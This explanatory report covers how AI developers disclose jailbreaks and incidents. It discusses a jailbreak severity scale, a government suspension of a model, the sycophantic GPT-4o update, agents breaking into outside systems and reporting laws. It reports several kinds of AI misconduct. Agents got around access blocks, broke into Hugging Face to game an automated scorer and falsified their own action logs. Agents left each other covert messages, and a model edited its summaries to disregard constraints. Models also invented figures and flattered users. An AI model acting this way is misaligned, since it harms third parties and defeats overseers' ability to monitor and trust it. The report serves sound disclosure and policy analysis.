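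| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. The hypothetical Log4Shell jailbreak mentioned earlier therefore scores zero today, although the model does essentially the same thing as in 2021.

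For other jailbreaks, Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise the level above the one the scores produce. A single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, may be dangerous enough by itself. The developer may have no quick way to block the technique. Or the jailbreak may become much more harmful when combined with others that remain open.

The first axis is decisive for Amazon's finding. If Anthropic's tests are right, weaker models could do everything in the paper and the jailbreak is CJS-0. If the technique could have unlocked even a modest gain on harder code, the other axes would count too. The jailbreak would then score high for ease, because it needed only a differently worded request, and Moussouris's view that no real repair was possible would be a reason to raise the level. Anthropic and the administration could have used this scale on 12 June and still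 disagreed about the result, but they would have known which experiment to run.

### How disclosure and rival models change the score

The scale compares a jailbreak with other available tools, so the jailbreak's severity score falls as those tools improve. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because blocking a request on one model protects few people if attackers can get the same answer elsewhere. Since scores can change, each one needs a date, and a finder who has withheld a method can reconsider when its score drops.

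However, under the same rule, one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity rating of another company's jailbreaks. Suppose a developer releases a model that will write a certain kind of attack for anyone. A jailbreak that makes Fable write the same attack then adds nothing on this scale, although the attack is as harmful as before and more people can carry it out. If every developer judged its own safeguards this way, each could cite the others' weak safeguards and none would have a reason to fix the problem. A regulator would therefore need to measure the total harm that all available models make possible, as well as what each jailbreak adds.

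Publishing a jailbreak, by contrast, raises its score. As an invented example, suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4 and a jailbreak scores 2 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 3 for ease. While a trusted finder keeps it secret, discoverability is 0 and the total is 7. If the finder publishes the full method, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11, though the technique is unchanged.

A company that uses the score to decide what to disclose might rate a jailbreak as low because it is secret, conclude that publishing it is safe, and make it more severe by publishing it. Secrecy agreements can also keep scores low, so a company that requires them may appear to have fewer serious jailbreaks than one that lets finders publish. The assessor could prevent the publishing mistake by giving each jailbreak two scores, one for its current severity and one for its severity if the method became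 public. Engineers would use the current score to decide how urgently to act, and the company would use the second to decide whether to publish.

A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at zero in both cases, so in Anthropic's view there was little danger in discussing Amazon's technique. Anthropic described it in general terms on the night of the order, and Moussouris gave more detail within days, weeks before the new classifier was in use. The suspension had taken Fable offline by then, which had the side effect of making open discussion safer because no one could try the technique on it.

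### Acting on an unconfirmed report

The government had some good reasons to act quickly. Anthropic had warned that the earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from using similar abilities. The warning about the jailbreak came from a major investor that stood to lose money if the model failed. A developer also has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor, so officials could not simply take Anthropic's word.

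Anthropic objected that every model has narrow jailbreaks, and that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. 0DIN's figures support the first claim. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5, although the suspension cut its test of Fable short.

The objection shows that a model shouldn't be withdrawn merely because a jailbreak exists, but not that this jailbreak was harmless. One narrow jailbreak in a model with exceptional hacking skills could matter more than a hundred in an ordinary model, so 11 jailbreaks in Fable are not necessarily less worrying than 91 in Opus 4.8. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a better argument because it addresses the consequences of this particular technique.

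A simple calculation shows when it is reasonable to suspend a model before anyone has confirmed a report. Let

- *q* be the probability that the jailbreak gives attackers a serious new ability,
- *H* be the expected harm per day if it does and the model stays available, and
- *C* be the daily cost of a suspension, including the loss to defenders who use the model.

A suspension is worthwhile while

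*q* × *H* > *C*

If *H* is 50 times *C*, a suspension breaks even when *q* is 2%. Officials who had just heard Jassy's warning could reasonably have put *q* higher than that. But *H* should include only harm that attackers could not do with other models, and *q* should fall with each test in which a weaker model does the same thing. The case for a suspension was therefore strongest on the first evening and should have weakened as results came in, but Fable stayed offline until 1 July.

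An export control was also a poor fit for the problem. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the order would have let American attackers keep using the jailbreak while shutting out Anthropic's own Canadian and British researchers. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to trusted partners. Many of them were using it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did.

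The legal basis was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The rules on exports inside the United States cover the release of technology or source code. A person who types a question into Fable sees neither its parameters nor its code. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers, but the department has said that potential access to technology is not a release. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

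### What a rule fixed in advance would have required

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation on new models, but officials still had no working procedure for such a case.

A rule written beforehand would first have specified who checks a report. Bessent could have sent Amazon's paper to CAISI on 11 June, with instructions to reproduce the technique on Fable, try it on harder code and compare the results with those of other available models. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could match the results it had seen, so a first comparison need not have taken weeks. The rule would also have required giving the developer the evidence in writing. Anthropic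 says the government had given it only a verbal account by the time the order arrived.

The rule would then have based the developer's required response on the test result. The developer might only have had to report its planned response if the jailbreak added nothing to what other models offered. It might have had to block the technique within days if the jailbreak was serious, and suspend the model at once if it was critical. While CAISI was still testing, Anthropic could have set its classifiers to block nearly all work on software security and left Fable available for everything else. A suspension would have ended after a fixed number of days unless officials produced new evidence.

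Such a rule would be hard to keep current, because a threshold defined by comparison with GPT-5.5 would go out of date within months. The government would also be unwise to rely only on a scale that developers wrote. It might have secret intelligence about an attacker that it could not show the company. An independent reviewer with security clearance could examine that intelligence, and the company would still learn what it had to fix.

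The rule would also have to apply to every company. Jassy had warned about all the leading models, but a US official told *The Information* that the administration was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other companies. OpenAI did, however, limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

### What developers may conclude about telling governments

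When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to tell the government more. It said it would quickly investigate "significant jailbreaks" and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and give them its new safeguards to test. It would share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them and take part in a planned government clearing house for vulnerabilities. It would also give officials earlier access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and have staff watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

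These promises depend on what counts as significant. If Anthropic uses its own severity scale to decide, it would probably rate Amazon's finding as CJS-0 and might not report it. The promises would then not cover the case that prompted them. Anthropic could address this by also telling officials about any jailbreak that another company has confirmed, and how severe it considers the jailbreak.

One lesson for developers is to tell officials about a jailbreak before someone else does. Officials heard about this one from Amazon and were suspicious of Anthropic's explanation. They might have reacted more calmly if Anthropic had sent them the paper with a comparison of weaker models, although they already distrusted the company.

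Other companies may draw less helpful conclusions. A developer might decide that a written record of a jailbreak is dangerous to have. It might also try to leave less to jailbreak by removing abilities that defenders need, a possibility security experts raised with Axios. Companies that test each other's models may also hesitate. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their company having "snitched". A less friendly rival could use the same route deliberately, since almost any model has some narrow jailbreak to report.

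Nobody has yet shown that developers are reporting less because of the order, and Anthropic, at least, has promised to report more. But its published commitments contain no mention of officials agreeing in return to test a finding before they act on it. Researchers ask developers for a safe harbour before admitting they broke a model's safeguards, and developers now have a similar reason to ask governments for one.

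## Harmful behaviour without an attacker: GPT-4o in 2025 and the agent break-ins of 2026

Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak by testing Fable's safeguards. Models also cause harm when nobody is trying to make them, both in ordinary use and in their developers' own tests. There may then be no outside finder to decide whom to tell. The developer often learns of the failure first and decides how much to tell its users, the victims and the government.

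### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traced the problem to training. It rates a model's practice answers using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

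Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results and a small group of users liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

That November, *The New York Times* gave a less flattering account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, the team responsible for the model's tone had found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because users came back more often. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the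 warning came outside the formal testing, but outsiders cannot check. The investigation also describes an earlier sign of trouble, puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted many examples on social media of ChatGPT praising dubious and harmful ideas. Late on Sunday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote a post calling the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promising fixes (VentureBeat, 2025). That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

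OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and listed some planned improvements. It disclosed the testers' doubts, and its decision to release the model despite them, only in a longer explanation on 2 May, which also gave details of the training. OpenAI also admitted in the second post that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the first post "relatively thin". He compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI gave no measure in either post of how much more sycophantic the model had become, and did not say whether anyone had been harmed.

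OpenAI had little safety reason to withhold anything, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a chatbot flatters people. OpenAI could also fix the problem more completely than developers can usually fix a jailbreak, because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. It could not have hidden the behaviour from the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, but those users could not see the testers' doubts. If the release notes had mentioned those doubts, people who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice would have had a reason to be cautious. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

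### Agents that entered outside systems

An AI agent uses tools such as a web browser, so it can do damage on computers unconnected to its developer. In 2026, agents from several companies entered or altered outside systems during the companies' own tests and training, though the companies had not intended this.

In one of the earlier cases, OpenAI's agents wrote to a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not tell reporters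 when it had arrived, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic among several developers that reported such incidents months after they happened.

Less is known about the other companies. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to a brief mention in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian local news article. The article calls it the first known case of its kind, which is doubtful if Anthropic's incidents began in April. The Indian Express also lists Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but gives no dates or description of what their agents did.

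| Case (all 2026) | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Government told | Public told | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | Unknown, but before September | Unknown | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, since the victim was a government agency | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
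| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though it had already detected the attack | Unknown | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google, three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By late September | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By mid-September | Unknown |

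In all three OpenAI cases, somebody else told the public first. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* describes another, an intrusion into the software library RubyGems that OpenAI acknowledged only after others had reported it. Anthropic announced its own incidents, but dates are missing, so readers cannot judge whether it or the other developers warned their victims faster than OpenAI did.

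### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of a test. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the block and read non-public files.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the Australian press that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that there was no evidence it had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

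OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in at the time. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched the records of billions of test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare case. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The agency therefore had no warning for 84 days, and OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least the last 29 of them.

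Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. They show that OpenAI then wrote to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had used, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about it on 19 September, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September.

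OpenAI had used a channel meant for outsiders reporting bugs. Besides the bug itself, the agency urgently needed to know that someone had already exploited it and that OpenAI was responsible. Australia caused most of the nine-day delay between the email and the call to the prime minister's office. OpenAI could still have shortened it by phoning the agency or contacting the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, which got involved only on 15 September.

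OpenAI at first attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

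Some of OpenAI's checking was necessary. OpenAI assured the agency by email that there was no evidence of access to patients' records or of continuing access to the server, and it could not responsibly have said that without looking. But it could have reported that an agent had got in as soon as the security team had documented the break-in, and sent the assurances later.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. For example, he said it had notified the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another break-in. An Anthropic executive promised to notify Australia "within a matter of days, or sooner" if his company found such a case. He said a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found none involving Australian government sites.

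When Albanese made his announcement, officials thought the agents' visits to three other health and crime-statistics websites had been normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. The government had meanwhile set up a task force to review the break-in and consider whether anyone had committed a crime.

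### How OpenAI learned that it had attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's network. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its intruder had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. The companies compared evidence, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

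OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before it understood what had happened, and Hugging Face's reply supplied the missing fact. A victim has evidence that can speed up the developer's investigation, which is a good argument against the month OpenAI spent on the Medicare case.

### Two reports on the same attack

OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's 37-page technical report covers the months before the attack and the company's response. According to OpenAI, in May agents in training began leaving each other messages in a shared software store. Late that month, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, another alert led staff to a security test in which agents were using the store the same way, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

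On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the store. It told the store's maker, JFrog, about the software flaw the next day, and resumed security tests the day after that. The attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. OpenAI could report the bug in a day because reporting bugs to vendors is routine. But nobody had told the leaders responsible for handling incidents how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals, and OpenAI conceded that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

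The outside team was two staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They focused on what the agents did and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside the task's limits.

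Wijk and colleagues also corrected the motive given in OpenAI's first statement (2026), which said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a security test. The team found that the agents could already produce the required answers by cheating, and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make it accept those answers. Many of the agents' tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

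The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the team examined contained falsified entries, all apparently small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but if an agent can alter its own records, even an honest developer may disclose incorrect evidence.

Each report leaves something out. OpenAI identified one affected company only as "Organization 1". Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's July report contained more technical evidence. Wijk and colleagues supplied some of the missing instructions, reporting that OpenAI had told the agents that they must use only one specified weakness in each target and that any other approach would fail the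 test.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI gave the outside researchers a lot of access. They spent six days in its offices over three visits, read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke to nine staff members. They accepted no fee, though OpenAI let them use roughly $400,000 worth of its models for free for the analysis.

But OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It and the researchers agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the terms of the investigation. The researchers said that the text disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident, the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication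 and did not check its claims.

So the outside researchers did not verify when OpenAI knew about the agents' behaviour or who decided to let the tests continue. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings, but it has not published a separate report by them. Anyone judging whether OpenAI told people soon enough must therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own dates.

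Wijk and colleagues also disclosed a weakness in their method. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that the model had misled them. They could not question the other model involved, an internal prototype that about 95% of the agents ran on.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further, with outsiders tracing misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judging whether the developer's fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing a narrower set of basic facts sooner. I would also have investigations cover the developer's own conduct, because that is where a company has the most to gain from limiting questions. An investigator with legal powers, like those who examine plane crashes, would not have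 to negotiate for answers.

### What differs from a jailbreak

Anyone with an account can find a jailbreak and use the prompts to prove it. But when an agent misbehaves in an internal test, the developer often has the only complete evidence. Hugging Face detected its intruder, and the researchers who found the wiki posts could reconstruct deleted pages from the site's history, but neither had the agents' reasoning or instructions. Services Australia had noticed nothing. If the developer stays silent about an incident like that, there may be nobody else who has found it and can press the developer to disclose it.

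A break-in also has an identifiable victim. Nobody can list the people a jailbreak might harm, so a warning about one has to go to developers or the public. Services Australia could act on a warning itself, and within days of reading the email it closed the weakness, searched its logs and took the portal offline. Until then, another attacker could have used the same weakness. The victim should therefore get the full technical details immediately, including those that nobody should publish yet.

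Publishing a description of the behaviour helps attackers much less than publishing a jailbreak. A report that agents facing impossible tasks broke into a website to learn how a scorer worked contains no prompt to copy. The dangerous details are the weaknesses in the victim's software and any passwords the agents found. The ordinary rules of software disclosure work well for these details because owners can usually patch the weaknesses and cancel the passwords. OpenAI followed those rules with JFrog.

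Publishing a detailed account of how the agents organised themselves still carries some risk. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of cooperating agents deliberately, and the account might give them ideas. But defenders need it to prepare, and an attacker would also need a capable model with its safeguards weakened or removed.

### Are there good reasons to wait?

OpenAI attributed the delay to its investigation. By October it was searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and it had notified over 100 organisations. A search on that scale will produce some false alarms, which take up recipients' time. The scale also explains why OpenAI took until August to find the Medicare break-in, but not the delay over the following month, when it already knew which agency to contact.

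Waiting makes more sense for the public account than for the warning to the victim. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, which came only a day after the discovery and labelled the findings preliminary, got the motive at least partly wrong. That error did not stop Hugging Face from repairing its systems. A developer can therefore tell the victim within hours, publish the basic facts within days and explain the cause later.

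Legal exposure is harder to assess because companies rarely admit to it. An Australian task force was considering possible crimes, and OpenAI's report mentions outside lawyers and the experts hired to assist them. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company to say little. But no public evidence shows that legal caution caused the delay over Medicare, and a short notice of unauthorised access need not concede liability. The delay also created another problem, since Albanese complained about how late the notice came and how it was given, as well as about the break-in.

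The victim may want a delay too. In September the security chief at Services Australia texted the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. A few days of silence were reasonable while his staff took the portal offline and checked their logs. A veto with no end date would have been harder to justify, because embarrassment can make a public agency as reluctant to publish as a company, and other organisations needed to know what to look for. As with the embargoes described earlier, the two sides could have agreed on a date after which either could publish.

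### Should developers disclose failures seen only in testing?

OpenAI knew about the German wiki before the researchers did. It later said it had kept quiet because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Neither reason is convincing, because the wiki belonged to somebody else whatever OpenAI called the episode, and a repeat of known behaviour suggests that the earlier fix failed or was never made.

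All the OpenAI break-ins began in internal testing or training, so where an incident began is a poor test of whether to disclose it. Whether its effects stayed inside the company matters more. If they reached anyone outside, the company should tell that person, even if the damage was trivial.

The harder cases are those in which the behaviour stayed inside the company. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers some of these cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. One unreleased model had edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of this. In another case a model could not retrieve some earnings figures, so it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had requested.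 OpenAI conceded that its past disclosures had been "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

There is a good case for publishing such failures. The messages that agents left each other in May harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but by July agents were using the same kind of channel to organise an attack. Disclosure also prompts developers to look for similar failures. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during the search that followed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic searched its own transcripts after the same attack. If OpenAI had described the messages in May, other developers could have checked for similar ones two months earlier.

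On the other hand, models misbehave constantly during training, and developers correct most of it before release. A company that published every instance would make the important ones hard to find. It would also look worse than a rival that had not searched, which gives every developer a reason to search less. OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, and readers cannot tell from the reports whether OpenAI's models are improving.

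A workable rule would treat rare and common failures differently. Developers could publish a report each time a model escapes a restriction, conceals what it did or defeats monitoring, since other companies probably rely on similar controls. For common problems, such as invented figures, they could publish each model's rate, measured the same way each time.

OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag a case, which might have helped in May, when the people who saw the agents' messages were not the people in charge of incidents. But OpenAI's own staff decide what to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed deadline.

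The most serious incidents could therefore stay private the longest. When the framework came out, OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in for at least five weeks, and the Australian public learned of it eight days later. A ministerial adviser in Canberra read about the new deadlines and asked Services Australia whether they applied to its case. OpenAI could fix this by setting a deadline for notifying victims that starts on the day it identifies them, however long the rest of the investigation takes.

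## Laws that require reports: California, New York and the European Union

Developers used to decide for themselves whether to tell a government that a model had failed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no information on how OpenAI would report serious incidents, or on whether it had committed to notify governments if a model crossed a danger threshold. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to make some reports to government offices. California's law does not require anyone to warn the person or company whose system a model has entered.

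### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
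3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

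New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk identically, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law. The main difference is that New York's reporting deadline is much shorter.

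Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

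The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A developer that signs it promises a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The developer also promises updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

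| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
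| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary | Uncertain; the department may pass reports on | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
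| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

New York's penalty figures come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which reported them when Hochul signed the original act. The 24-hour rule comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

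New York's 72-hour deadline may be less strict than it looks. California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, but New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred. If a company spends a month deciding whether a model's deception increased catastrophic risk, the 72 hours may not start until it has decided.

Neither deadline covers the time before someone notices the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so a reporting deadline would have done little to shorten it, though better monitoring might have.

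California's fine is also small for the companies that can incur it. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of their revenue. A smaller company with an equally powerful model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under SB 53. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

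### Reports and penalties so far

California has opened a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially, as described in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES has to publish yearly summaries of the reports, with companies' names removed, but only from 1 January 2027. For the law's first year, nobody outside government can tell how many reports the portal has received, if any.

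The European Commission has received an incident report from OpenAI, so at least one developer has used the reporting channel. That doesn't mean that the Commission considered the event a serious incident, or that the report was on time. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty for a late or missing report, and New York cannot impose one until its law takes effect.

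### A jailbreak with no known misuse

If a researcher tells a developer about a universal jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, and nobody is known to have misused it, SB 53 does not require the developer to report it. Nobody has been hurt, and the law covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas here a user has deceived the model. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. New York's law should give the same result.

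The researcher could use California's portal himself. But the form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the state may ignore his report because it is only required to review those from developers.

The jailbreak is not a serious incident in the EU either, because it has not led to any of the listed harms. However, signatories to the Code send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and must update it if they have reason to think their case for accepting those risks no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for weapons could well be such a reason, though the developer decides whether it is. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably not have triggered an incident report under any of the three laws.

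### An agent that enters an outside system

California's law covers some of these cases, but it may not cover the agent that read non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal. The agent carried out something like a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the three kinds of conduct the law includes, but the damage was far below the law's threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that any harm counts once a risk of this kind comes true, but that reading seems weak because the scale is part of the definition.

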